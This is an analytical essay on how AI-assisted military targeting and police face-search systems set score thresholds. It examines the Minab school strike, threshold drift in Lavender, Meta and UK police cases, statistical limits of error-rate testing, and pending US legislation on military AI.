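A preliminary US assessment in March found that American forces were responsible for the school strike, although President Trump had blamed Iran. Bloomberg reported in June that the full inquiry had finished in April, but the Pentagon did not release it. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources saying the investigation had been with a military command for months.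 Leaders had also delayed ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

In September, Bloomberg published a longer account of the inquiry, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed outdated intelligence and satellite imagery, staff cuts that included the office responsible for protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since it was one of several causes they named.

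The United Nations called the strike a war crime, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). An honest mistake is not normally a war crime, so the accusation depends on what the attackers knew or chose to ignore. The 2019 correction is relevant to that question, as is Just Security's statement that, according to recent reporting, commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

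### What part did AI play?

The database already wrongly listed the school as a naval base, and nobody has published evidence that an AI program made that classification. US forces made a similar mistake without such a program in 1999, when they relied on outdated maps and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Former officials told O'Connor that in Iran the AI systems had largely worked as programmed.

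Investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. It also reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which could explain why nobody had updated the file.

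Bloomberg's officials could be right about over-reliance even if every program worked as intended. Erfan's summary describes an AI system doing work that used to take human analysts hours. Analysts would probably have found the school if they had used some of that time to look at recent imagery or search for the building's name, but not if they had only consulted the same database. The 2019 analyst's discovery is some evidence that they would have found it, since it shows that a person who looked closely could spot the error. But that discovery had no effect, so more human review would not have been enough unless someone also connected the two databases.

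We can't infer from the strike what Maven's error rate was, or whether it was higher than that of analysts working alone. A process that made fewer errors per target than the old one, but handled ten times as many targets, could still have produced one disaster among 1,000 targets.

### The changes after Minab

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since changed its software and review procedures, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, the command made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more publicly available information about civilian activity, and the command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned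 targets before a strike.

These changes address the known failures at Minab. A program that compared the database with the school's website could have flagged the contradiction. But Maven still can't correct the official database by itself, so another headquarters could later retrieve the same false record. Some defence officials still worry that outdated intelligence will cause more deaths. Pentagon officials stress that people still make every strike decision, as the rules already required at the time of the Minab strike.

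### Could AI make review better?

The best argument for using AI in review is that it can help people decide which cases to examine. In the invented headquarters, 1,000 nominations included 100 mistakes, and reviewers with six minutes for each case approved 74 of the mistakes. Suppose a checking program flags 90 of the 100 mistakes, along with 90 of the 900 correct targets. If reviewers spend all their time on those 180 cases, they have 33 minutes for each and catch 73 mistakes, so 27 get through instead of 74.

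If the checking program uses the same faulty records as the nominating program, it might flag only 30 of the 100 mistakes. Reviewers would then have 50 minutes for each flagged case, but 72 mistakes would still get through, nearly as many as before. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the checking program uses information that the nominating program doesn't. Central Command's decision to add open-source intelligence is promising for this reason.

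Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The company could support that claim with an experiment. Testers could mix old target files whose true status they now know into a realistic queue, including files on schools and clinics that a database once listed as military. They would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the program, and to have either an hour or six minutes per file. The program improves review if analysts who use it reject more of the civilian sites without rejecting more of the real targets. If it helps only when analysts have an hour, commanders should not use it to justify giving them six minutes.

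Counting reviewers' rejections in a real campaign is easier than testing reviewers with planted files, but much less informative. A fall in rejections from 10% to 2% could mean that the nominations have improved or that reviewers have stopped checking them. The planted files would distinguish the two explanations, because the testers know how many of those files are wrong.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's pending bill would require evidence that an AI system used to apply force makes errors no more often than trained human operators. That is a reasonable minimum, but it limits the error rate per decision, not the total number of errors. If a new system halves the share of strikes that are wrong and the military carries out ten times as many strikes, it will make five times as many wrong ones. The Iran war is poor evidence that a faster campaign saves lives overall by ending a war sooner, as a commander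 might argue. By late November, nearly nine months after the first 1,000 targets, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

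## Telling drift from justified revision

After a missile hit the school in Minab, US Central Command tightened its checks on targets. According to one officer, Israeli targeting teams in Gaza accepted lower Lavender scores on days when they were short of names. Both changed how much evidence a strike required, but only the Israeli change looks like threshold drift, because no accountable decision-maker openly made and justified it.

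### Four reasons for a longer list

Suppose an agency lists everyone who scores at least 0.9, and its scores are calibrated. A year later the list is twice as long, and an outsider wants to know why.

A minister may have signed an order lowering the cut-off to 0.8 and told parliament that the agency now treats a wrongful flag as four times as bad as a miss, instead of nine times. That is an open change of policy, and its opponents know who is responsible for it.

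The cut-off may instead have moved because engineers reviewed old cases and found that people who scored 0.8 turned out to be targets 90% of the time. The program's scores had been too low, so lowering the cut-off to 0.8 leaves the required probability unchanged. This is an update on new evidence, but it is only as reliable as the records behind it. If an agency presumes that the men it kills were fighters, its records will keep making the scores look too low, whether or not they are.

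The program may also have got worse while the cut-off stayed the same. If a war makes civilians change phones as often as militants do, only 60% of people who score 0.9 may be actual targets. Nobody has become more willing to risk an innocent life, and recalibrating the scores would restore the old standard. But if commanders learn of the problem and keep the same cut-off, they have accepted the lower probability, and the fall in accuracy has become threshold drift. Cancelling the checks that would have revealed the problem comes close to accepting it.

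Finally, a team under pressure for names may have started accepting 0.8 without telling anyone.

| Why the list grew | Score cut-off | Chance that the last person on the list is a target | Where an inspector would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open change of policy | 0.8 | 80% | A signed order |
| Update on new evidence | 0.8 | 90% | A check of past cases |
| Fall in accuracy | 0.9 | 60% | A fresh sample of flagged people |
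| Drift | 0.8 | 80% | The program's settings, compared with the orders |

The numbers for the minister's order and the team's shortcut are identical, so even perfect data on errors could not distinguish them. We therefore have to test for drift by examining how the change came about.

### Four tests

- Did anyone record the change, with its date and the old and new settings?
- Did the decision come from someone who has to answer for the results?
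- Did that person have evidence about both kinds of error?
- Can the institution go back, and did anyone say what would make it do so?

Secret orders complicate the test of whether a change was recorded, because everyone inside an army may know about an order while the public knows nothing. Armies have good reasons to hide their exact criteria from an enemy, so they cannot always be expected to publish them. But the record should reach somebody who does not benefit from the change, such as a court, a legislature or an independent inspector.

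The test about evidence needs care too, because a threshold depends on both facts and values. A commander who lowers it because the program has improved is making a factual claim and should have error rates to support it. If a president lowers it because he thinks letting terrorists escape is worse than his predecessor thought, he is making a value judgement, which no error rate could prove right. We can still ask him to estimate how many more innocent people the change will put at risk and how many more terrorists it will catch, because without that estimate he doesn't know what tradeoff he is making.

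Reversibility here means being able to change the threshold setting back, since deaths can't be undone. The simplest way to provide for this is to give the setting an expiry date, because someone then has to decide to continue it.

A change that passes all four tests can still be wrong. When an officer who has seen a bad strike quietly starts asking for more proof, the change may be an improvement, but it fails the tests and is still drift. The officer's superiors may be counting on strikes that no longer happen, and none of them has agreed to the extra misses.

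### How careful people drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one route to drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage and concluded that the ring still had a wide margin of safety, so the flights continued. When later flights brought more erosion, they judged it against the erosion they had already accepted. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing the seven astronauts aboard.

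Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, reporting the anomalies and formally accepting the risk before the next launch. Each step would therefore have passed the tests of recording and accountability, even though nobody had decided on the overall change from "no erosion" to "erosion within limits".

This account predicts that a threshold will fall through a series of small, documented reductions, each defended by the lack of any disaster since the last. An agency that goes from 0.95 to 0.87 in four steps of two points has cut the implied weight of striking an innocent person from 19 times that of letting a real target go to less than 7 times, though no single meeting discussed a cut of more than two points. Inspectors should compare the current setting with the original one as well as with last year's. They should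 also be suspicious of the defence, because undiscovered mistakes look like successes, and even ten strikes without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%.

Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, described a different route in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Written procedures required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews often went in earlier. They also kept using the radio frequency and transponder code meant for outside the zone, so the fighters could neither hear them nor identify them electronically. Controllers on a radar plane, who were supposed to track all the aircraft, gave no warning. The fighter pilots did not expect friendly helicopters,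 and when they flew past to look, they mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi aircraft.

Snook calls the slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Each group's habits suited its own work, and each assumed that the others were following the written procedures. On this account, the written threshold doesn't change, but each unit gradually adopts its own version, and the damage appears where one unit relies on another.

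Suppose 10% of a program's nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, so about 1% of approved targets are wrong. The technical team, trusting the reviewers, loosens the cut-off until 30% of nominations are wrong. If reviewers still caught 90% of the mistakes, 4% of approved targets would be wrong. Meanwhile the reviewers, trusting the program, shorten their checks until they catch only 25% of the mistakes. With the old cut-off, 8% of approved targets would then be wrong. With both changes, 24% are wrong.

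The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation works within three boundaries: it must not go broke, overwork its staff or become unsafe. Managers push it away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second, and both pushes lead towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort. If there are several layers of protection, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody finds out where the safety boundary was until the other layers fail too.

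On Rasmussen's account, a cut-off can drift in either direction. A targeting team that managers judge by its output will lower the cut-off when it runs short of names. A fraud office with too few staff to handle its alerts will raise the cut-off and let more fraud through, with no more authority to make the change than the targeting team had. To predict the direction, an inspector needs to know which shortage the staff feel.

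All three accounts grew out of accidents, which limits what we can conclude from them. An investigator who knows that the helicopters crashed can trace the events backwards and call every step drift. Most organisations depart from their procedures every day without hurting anyone, and some of those departures are better than the procedure. The theories are useful for identifying where a threshold might slip, but not for estimating how often that happens.

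### Does experience push the cut-off down?

There is a more specific argument that targeting thresholds will tend to fall:

1. Institutions adjust their cut-offs in response to the mistakes they notice.
2. Some missed fighters go on to attack, and an attack is hard to overlook.
3. Many wrongful strikes happen where nobody investigates, and staff may record the dead as fighters.
4. Institutions therefore notice a larger share of the harm from misses than of the harm from wrongful strikes.
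5. So experience pushes the cut-off down, even if nobody comes to care less about innocent people.

The cost rule shows how large the effect could be. An agency that considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a miss should set its cut-off at 0.9. If it notices half of its misses but only one in 20 of its wrongful strikes, and sets its cut-off by what it notices, it will act as though a wrongful strike were 0.9 times as bad as a miss. Its cut-off will fall to about 0.47.

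The argument supports the claim that the cut-off falls to a lower level and then stops falling. For it to keep falling, the blind spot has to grow, for instance because misclassified deaths feed into the records that analysts use to judge the next case.

The premise about missed fighters is weaker than it looks. Most of them never do anything that an analyst could trace to a decision not to strike, so an agency knows of only a few of its misses. Those few are vivid, and each has a name and a file that someone closed. The premise about wrongful strikes has better support. Israeli reviews rarely tried to count the civilian dead, according to the New York Times investigation of the army's orders, and Biden's officials struggled to get reliable figures for American strikes.

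The argument also omits output, the signal staff see most often. Raising the cut-off shortens the list that same day. Managers who reward long lists will press for a lower cut-off whether or not anyone has attacked.

Scandals, however, push the cut-off up. One wrongful strike that reporters document can change an institution more than hundreds that go unreported. Press coverage of the deaths in Kabul and Baghuz preceded a 2022 Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Minab strike led to new checks. If scandals come often enough, they could cancel or reverse the downward pressure.

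I expect thresholds to loosen slowly while nobody is checking them, then tighten suddenly after a disaster, and to do this repeatedly. The years around Minab fit this pattern. Officials involved in the inquiry named staff cuts, including cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians, among the causes of the strike.

Scandals are also a poor substitute for counting errors, because whether a mistaken strike becomes a scandal depends on who died and where. A strike that hits a school or kills two Western hostages leads to an inquiry, but one that kills a farmer alone on a road usually doesn't. The reform that follows a scandal also tends to fix the particular failure that caused it, so a new rule to check buildings against the internet would not protect the farmer.

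### The targeting record

The changes described so far look very different when the four tests are applied to them.

| Change | Direction | Who decided | Known evidence about errors | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential rules of 2013 and 2022 | Tighter | President, in writing | No published estimate | Policy change |
| Presidential rules of 2017, restored in 2025 | Looser | President, in writing; the 2017 text stayed secret until 2021 | No published estimate | Policy change, badly disclosed |
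| Lower certainty for adult men in some countries | Looser | Officials, in country rules | None known | Drift from the stated policy |
| Israeli casualty limit of 7 October 2023 | Looser | Military leadership, in a secret order | None known | Deliberate, but not open |
| Israeli limits of November 2023 and January 2024 | Tighter | Military leadership, in secret orders | None known | Deliberate, but not open |
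| Adopting Lavender's lists without full checks | Looser | The army, reportedly | A sample of several hundred names | Partly justified |
| Lower Lavender scores on slow days | Looser | Targeting teams, by one officer's account | None known | Drift, if the account is right |
| Central Command's checks after Minab | Tighter | A military command | One disaster and its inquiry | Justified revision |

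Four presidential decisions in twelve years tightened the targeting rules, loosened them, tightened them again and loosened them again. These changes reflect a political disagreement, between leaders whom voters could remove, about how to weigh wrongful strikes against missed targets. Calling them drift would make the word mean little more than "a change I dislike". The complaint about the 2017 rules should be that the public could not read them for four years.

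The exception for adult men is a harder case because someone wrote it down. But it was in separate country rules, so the standard in force differed from the policy a president had signed. I count that as drift, even though a diligent reader could have found the exception in those rules.

A president can openly let commanders approve their own strikes. That decision passes the test of accountability, but it doesn't set how much evidence the commanders will require. It is usually impossible to test whether their standards later slipped, because the public record has no figure for the strength of evidence behind each strike. Changes in how many bystander deaths they will accept have been equally hard to test since the Pentagon dropped its casualty limits in 2018.

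The Israeli army's use of Lavender is one of the most notorious cases of loosening, but it also has the best evidence about errors. Intelligence staff reportedly checked a sample before the army let officers adopt the system's lists, and no president is known to have made such a check before loosening a standard. The sample covered only one cut-off and one kind of mistake, so it could not justify the lower scores that teams later accepted. The reported twenty-second checks also resemble Snook's practical drift, because the army's written procedure requires an analyst to examine each person independently.

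Half the changes in the record that came from a president or a senior command tightened standards, so the record as a whole does not show steady loosening. The unauthorised changes all loosened standards, but there are only a few of them, and loosening is more likely to come to light. An officer who is ashamed of approving too many strikes may talk to a reporter, while one who quietly approved too few has no reason to and leaves no casualties as evidence. There is at least slight evidence of informal restraint in Iraq in 2003, where planners dropped or modified risky targets before asking for approval. The evidence therefore shows that quiet loosening happens, but not that it is more common than quiet tightening.

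### Meta's temporary threshold

Nobody has published the score cut-offs used in the military cases, but some of Meta's are known and offer a comparison. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made its automatic filters more aggressive. Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023), in *Inside Meta Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, reported that managers then tightened the comment filters again, but only for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the figures from their Wall Street Journal report. Meta lowered how likely a comment had to be offensive before the filters acted from 80% to 40% across the region, and then to 25% for Palestinians.

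Meta confirmed the substance of the change when a spokesperson explained it to the Journal by saying that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules. The percentages come from the newspaper's reporting. If they are calibrated probabilities, Meta went from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed one to treating it as a third as bad.

This explanation has the same flaw as the case for accepting lower certainty for adult men, since a calibrated program's scores would already reflect the higher rate of rule-breaking. A lower cut-off would make sense only if the program scored those comments too low, and then the right fix would be to correct the scores.

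Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, separately confirmed that Meta had lowered its thresholds for removing posts automatically. The board wrote that this made Meta less likely to leave up violating content and more likely to remove innocent posts, as quoted in The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. Meta meant the change to be temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, according to the text reproduced by Cyrilla, a database of digital-rights law. Two months is not long in an ongoing war, but without a set end date, Meta was free to decide when the emergency was over.

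### Face searches by the British police

British police forces can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. A program scores how closely each one resembles the suspect and returns as candidates those above a face-match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test commissioned by the government. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The collection included the volunteer's own photograph in only some of the searches. In the rest, any candidate was a false positive.

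The last column below is calculated from the laboratory's rates, assuming that 150 of every 1,000 searches are for someone whose photograph is in the collection.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches for an absent person that returned someone else | Extra false alarms for each extra correct match, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
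| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | About 9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | About 120 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | About 370 |

False alarm rates differed by race and sex. At 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned someone else 9.9% of the time, against 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.85 the rate for Black women was 1.2%, and at 0.90 nobody was wrongly returned. A false match may make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database. Since most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph, those at risk from these searches are usually other Black women.

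Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to National Police Chiefs' Council documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025), the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

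### Which leads did the police lose?

The share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, but a wrong face counts as a potential match too. If the higher setting worked like 0.90 in the test, finding 92% of the people in the database and returning nobody else, then about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. Nearly three-quarters of the old "matches" would then have contained only wrong faces, and detectives would have lost nothing useful when those disappeared.

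However, photographs from real searches are worse than those used in the laboratory, and a blurred image may score low even when the program has found the right person. If 40% of searches were for someone in the database, and blur kept about two-thirds of those people below the new threshold, most of the lost leads would have been correct matches. The two published percentages are consistent with most of the lost leads being correct or most being false.

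There is some evidence for the first explanation. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Criminal Justice Committee* (2026), a letter to the Scottish Parliament, reports that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches in 2024/25 produced no potential match, mainly because the person was not in the database. That figure is so far from the national ones that it may have been counted differently, for example by including only matches that survived a human check. The police could settle the question by counting how often officers confirmed the match in searches that returned someone only at the old threshold, but no such count is public.

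### Was the reversal drift?

Raising the threshold passes all four tests. The council ordered the increase on the basis of measured error rates and could reverse it. Lowering the threshold again passes some of them. The council's documents record the decision, and an identifiable person was responsible for it. *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026), explains that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf. The Home Office issues no guidance on what the threshold should be.

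The reversal fails on evidence and on openness. The reported reason was a shortage of leads, but that doesn't show how many of the missing leads were correct. Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal, according to another answer by Jones. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, heard more than a year later and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In December 2025, fourteen months after police chiefs abandoned a setting that greatly reduced the bias, Lord Hanson, another Home Office minister, was still telling Parliament that testing helps to keep such programs at settings where bias is negligible (Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*).

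That is drift by the definition used here, although the chiefs did it deliberately and in one step. Rasmussen's account fits it better than Vaughan's because staff felt a shortage at once, while the risk fell on other people. Precedents did not build up slowly, as Vaughan describes.

The police can reasonably defend a low threshold. A candidate is only a lead, which a trained operator and an investigator must both check, so a false one should waste some time but do little other harm, while a miss may leave a rapist unidentified. A low threshold would be defensible for similar reasons in a program that only chose which houses a drone should watch. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

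The outcome then depends on the checks. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary from a company that sells such software, notes that inspectors also found police did not always log their searches. A force that keeps no record of why someone became a suspect is unlikely to discover that the reason was a wrong match. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, just as a lack of reported wrongful strikes is weak evidence when nobody counts them.

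### The number is still secret

The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is in use. The official *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a success rate of over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, a threshold of 0.85 fell short of that rate and 0.80 roughly reached it, which suggests the police use about 0.80 or lower.

In the year to March 2026, police made 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That is well above the 56% from before the threshold went up. The police may have loosened the threshold further or submitted better photographs, or the inspectorate may have counted a wider set of searches. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the threshold.

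Police Scotland was the only UK force to suspend its use of the search after the test results came out. On 4 November 2026 the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). It has also bought a replacement program.

A police force that keeps the same threshold when it changes software can still change its standard, because a score of 0.8 from one company's program may mean something quite different from 0.8 on another's. Campaigners accuse Essex Police of taking the 0.6 threshold for its live cameras from tests of a different company's program, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

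Ministers say the replacement can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. The old program also returned no wrong candidates for any group in the test at a strict setting of 0.90. Its success at finding people who were in the collection still varied, at 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. The police had tried a stricter setting and dropped it within about a month.

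## Fixing a threshold in advance

British police chiefs gave up their stricter face-match threshold when forces complained of losing leads. An institution that expects such pressure can commit to a threshold while it still has enough leads or targets. The commitment has to cover more than the threshold itself, because an institution can loosen its standard without changing that number.

### What has to be fixed

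Suppose an agency promises to keep errors in its strikes low, and later wants a longer target list. It can use any part of the promise it left unspecified to lengthen the list without breaking the promise. All figures in the table are invented.

| Part left open | What the agency can do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | Quote the false-positive rate instead of the share of the list that is wrong | In the town, 5% instead of 75% |
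| Definition of a target | Count traders who deal with the armed group | A man who is 55% likely to be a fighter becomes 96% likely to be a target |
| Test population | Test the program in the camp, then use it in the town | 6% of the list is wrong in the test, 75% in use |
| Cut-off | Promise a low average error rate, with no minimum for each person | 21 people who are each 70% likely to be innocent can join 160 strong cases, and the average stays under 10% |
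| Minimum review | Give reviewers six minutes for each case instead of an hour | Wrong approvals rise from 0.6% to 7.6% |
| Exceptions | Move strikes to places where 80% certainty is enough instead of 95% | If such places go from 10% of strikes to 75%, the wrong strikes allowed rise from 6.5% to about 16% |
| Who may change the rule | Let the targeting team adjust the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 | The implied weight on a wrongful strike falls from 9 times that of a miss to 4 times |

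When an agency fixes a threshold in advance, its error measure has to specify how staff will establish who a person really was. If staff presume that unidentified men were fighters, the agency can meet almost any limit on errors. The agency also has to name the version of the program that the cut-off applies to, because a score of 0.9 may correspond to a different probability after retraining. It could instead fix the probability itself, but then it also has to fix how often it will recalibrate the scores and whose records it will use.

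A Neyman–Pearson cap on false positives fixes the error measure and, for a given program, the cut-off, but not the other five parts.

### What a clean test proves

A commitment to an error rate is only useful if somebody can check that the system meets it. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets all *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, *np* is then about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. At this confidence level, it takes about 300 cases without an error to rule out rates above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

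Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if there are no errors, about 4,700 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two. Testers have to decide beforehand how many cases they will run and how many errors they will allow, because otherwise they can keep testing until the result looks good. Retakes cause the same problem. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error, but if its developer may take the test 14 times, the chance of passing at least once is about even.

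An honest developer needs a system much better than the standard to pass the clean test reliably. A system with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate allowed, would still fail about a quarter of the time.

The result also applies only to the kind of case tested. Testers can certify a false-positive rate of 0.1% if the program correctly passes over 3,000 civilians. If the program then screens the town at that rate and catches 80% of the fighters, about 6% of the people on its list will be innocent. To certify that only 0.1% of approved targets are wrong, testers need about 3,000 approved targets, and they need to know whether each was really a fighter.

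### Why war rarely supplies the cases

Small campaigns don't produce enough strikes for a test that needs 3,000. New America counted 126 operations in Somalia in 2025, and at that rate it would take about 24 years to reach that many. The Iran campaign passed 3,000 within days, but a test based on those strikes would give a result only after the places had been bombed, too late to protect the people in them.

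Investigators may never learn who died in a strike. If they would discover only one wrongful strike in five, 3,000 cases with no known errors support an upper bound of 0.5% on the error rate, instead of 0.1%. The general formula for the bound is 3/(*dn*), where *d* is the share of errors that investigators would find and *n* is the number of cases. Where nobody investigates, *d* is zero, so the absence of known errors is no evidence that the error rate is low.

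The cases are often not independent either. Targets drawn from one neglected database can all be wrong for the same reason, as can images from one flight. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike its members are. With 3,000 images in groups of 100 and a *ρ* of 0.2, the effective number is only about 144, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 2%.

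And the enemy changes. A program that passed in spring on last year's phone habits or vehicle markings has not passed on this autumn's.

Testers can avoid some of this when the targets are objects. On a test range, they can photograph thousands of tanks and lorries in different weather, know which is which, and measure how often a program confuses them. They can't stage membership of an armed group, because hired actors would show only what the testers already believe members do. Advance testing can therefore give much stronger evidence that a program recognises objects than that it picks out the right people, which SKYNET and Lavender were both meant to do.

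### What Congress has proposed

Several US senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision. The defence secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the weapon's error rate did not exceed that of human operators performing similar functions. This is the clearest performance standard in the proposals. Just Security notes that most of the others call for testing without specifying what a successful test should demonstrate.

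The Senate Armed Services Committee put the same ban, without the waiver, into its version of the annual defence bill. Just Security calls this version stronger, and formally it is, since no secretary could set the ban aside. But removing the waiver also removed the comparison with human operators. The remaining ban depends on how much human judgement counts as "appropriate", which is as open to interpretation as "reasonable certainty".

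Another section of the Senate bill partly addresses this. It would require that commanders or operators be able to supervise the system, intervene and stop it, and understand the setting it operates in. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement their risks require, and test them in realistic conditions to confirm that they work as intended. A program designed to be right nine times in ten could pass such a test while getting one target in ten wrong. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the section largely follows a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

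The ban covers weapons that act without enough human judgement. It would not apply to a program that proposes names for a person to approve, which is how the Israeli military describes its own practice. The House bill goes further and would make the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to cover AI that helps with planning, target development or the choice of weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The revised policy would have to cover testing, training, human responsibility and the ability to trace decisions, but the Pentagon would write the standards and could later rewrite them.

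The House text covers the systems that matter most for drift in target lists, but it lets the department that uses them set the thresholds. The Senate text restricts the department more tightly, but mostly for a different class of systems. As Just Security describes them, neither text sets a maximum error rate.

### Where the defence bill stands

None of this appears to be law yet. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached. The Senate committee approved its own version in June, but a motion on 14 July to limit debate on taking it up got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed.

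In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a bill. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include "robust guardrails". On 12 November, Democrats were trying to remove a section on weapons technology and Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's web page of documents on the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists neither a compromise text nor an enacted law.

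The bill therefore still seems to be pending in early December 2026, though the latest dated report is three weeks old. Delays of this length are common. Since the 1970s, such bills have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or mid-November, and the final votes often come in December or January. Negotiators from the two chambers can still drop or rewrite any of the AI provisions.

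### Is a human benchmark fixed?

Slotkin's comparison with human operators is attractive because it avoids choosing a number, but it has to compare false positives and misses separately. A single error rate combines the two. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are military and 50 are civilian. A careful operator spares every civilian vehicle but misses 60 military ones, for an error rate of 6%. A program that marks every vehicle as a target has an error rate of 5%, so it would pass a comparison of error rates even though all 50 civilian vehicles would be hit.

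The threshold also has to specify the conditions the human reviewers worked under. In the invented headquarters, the same reviewers let through far more mistakes when they had six minutes per case than when they had an hour. An agency that overworks its staff therefore makes its software easier to certify, because the software is compared with people who make more mistakes.

A threshold based on human performance can also shift because the software makes operators worse. Suppose operators are wrong 2% of the time when the law takes effect. After five years of approving a program's suggestions, they are out of practice and are wrong 4% of the time when they work alone. A program with a 3% error rate would have failed at the start but would now pass without any improvement. If operators then rely on that program and lose more practice, an even worse one could qualify later.

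The WARP Act, by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects operators' skills, including where it makes them worse. The assessment would reveal a decline in skills, but it wouldn't stop that decline from lowering the standard.

One remedy is to measure trained operators' error rate now, with adequate time and on cases whose answers are known, and record the result. A new system would have to match that rate or the current human rate, whichever is stricter. If operators were later wrong 4% of the time, a program that was wrong 3% of the time could still fail this test. Keeping the operators instead could cause extra deaths that year, which is a good reason to prefer the program to them, but both might still be too inaccurate to use. The army could also retrain its operators or strike less often until a person or program met the old standard.

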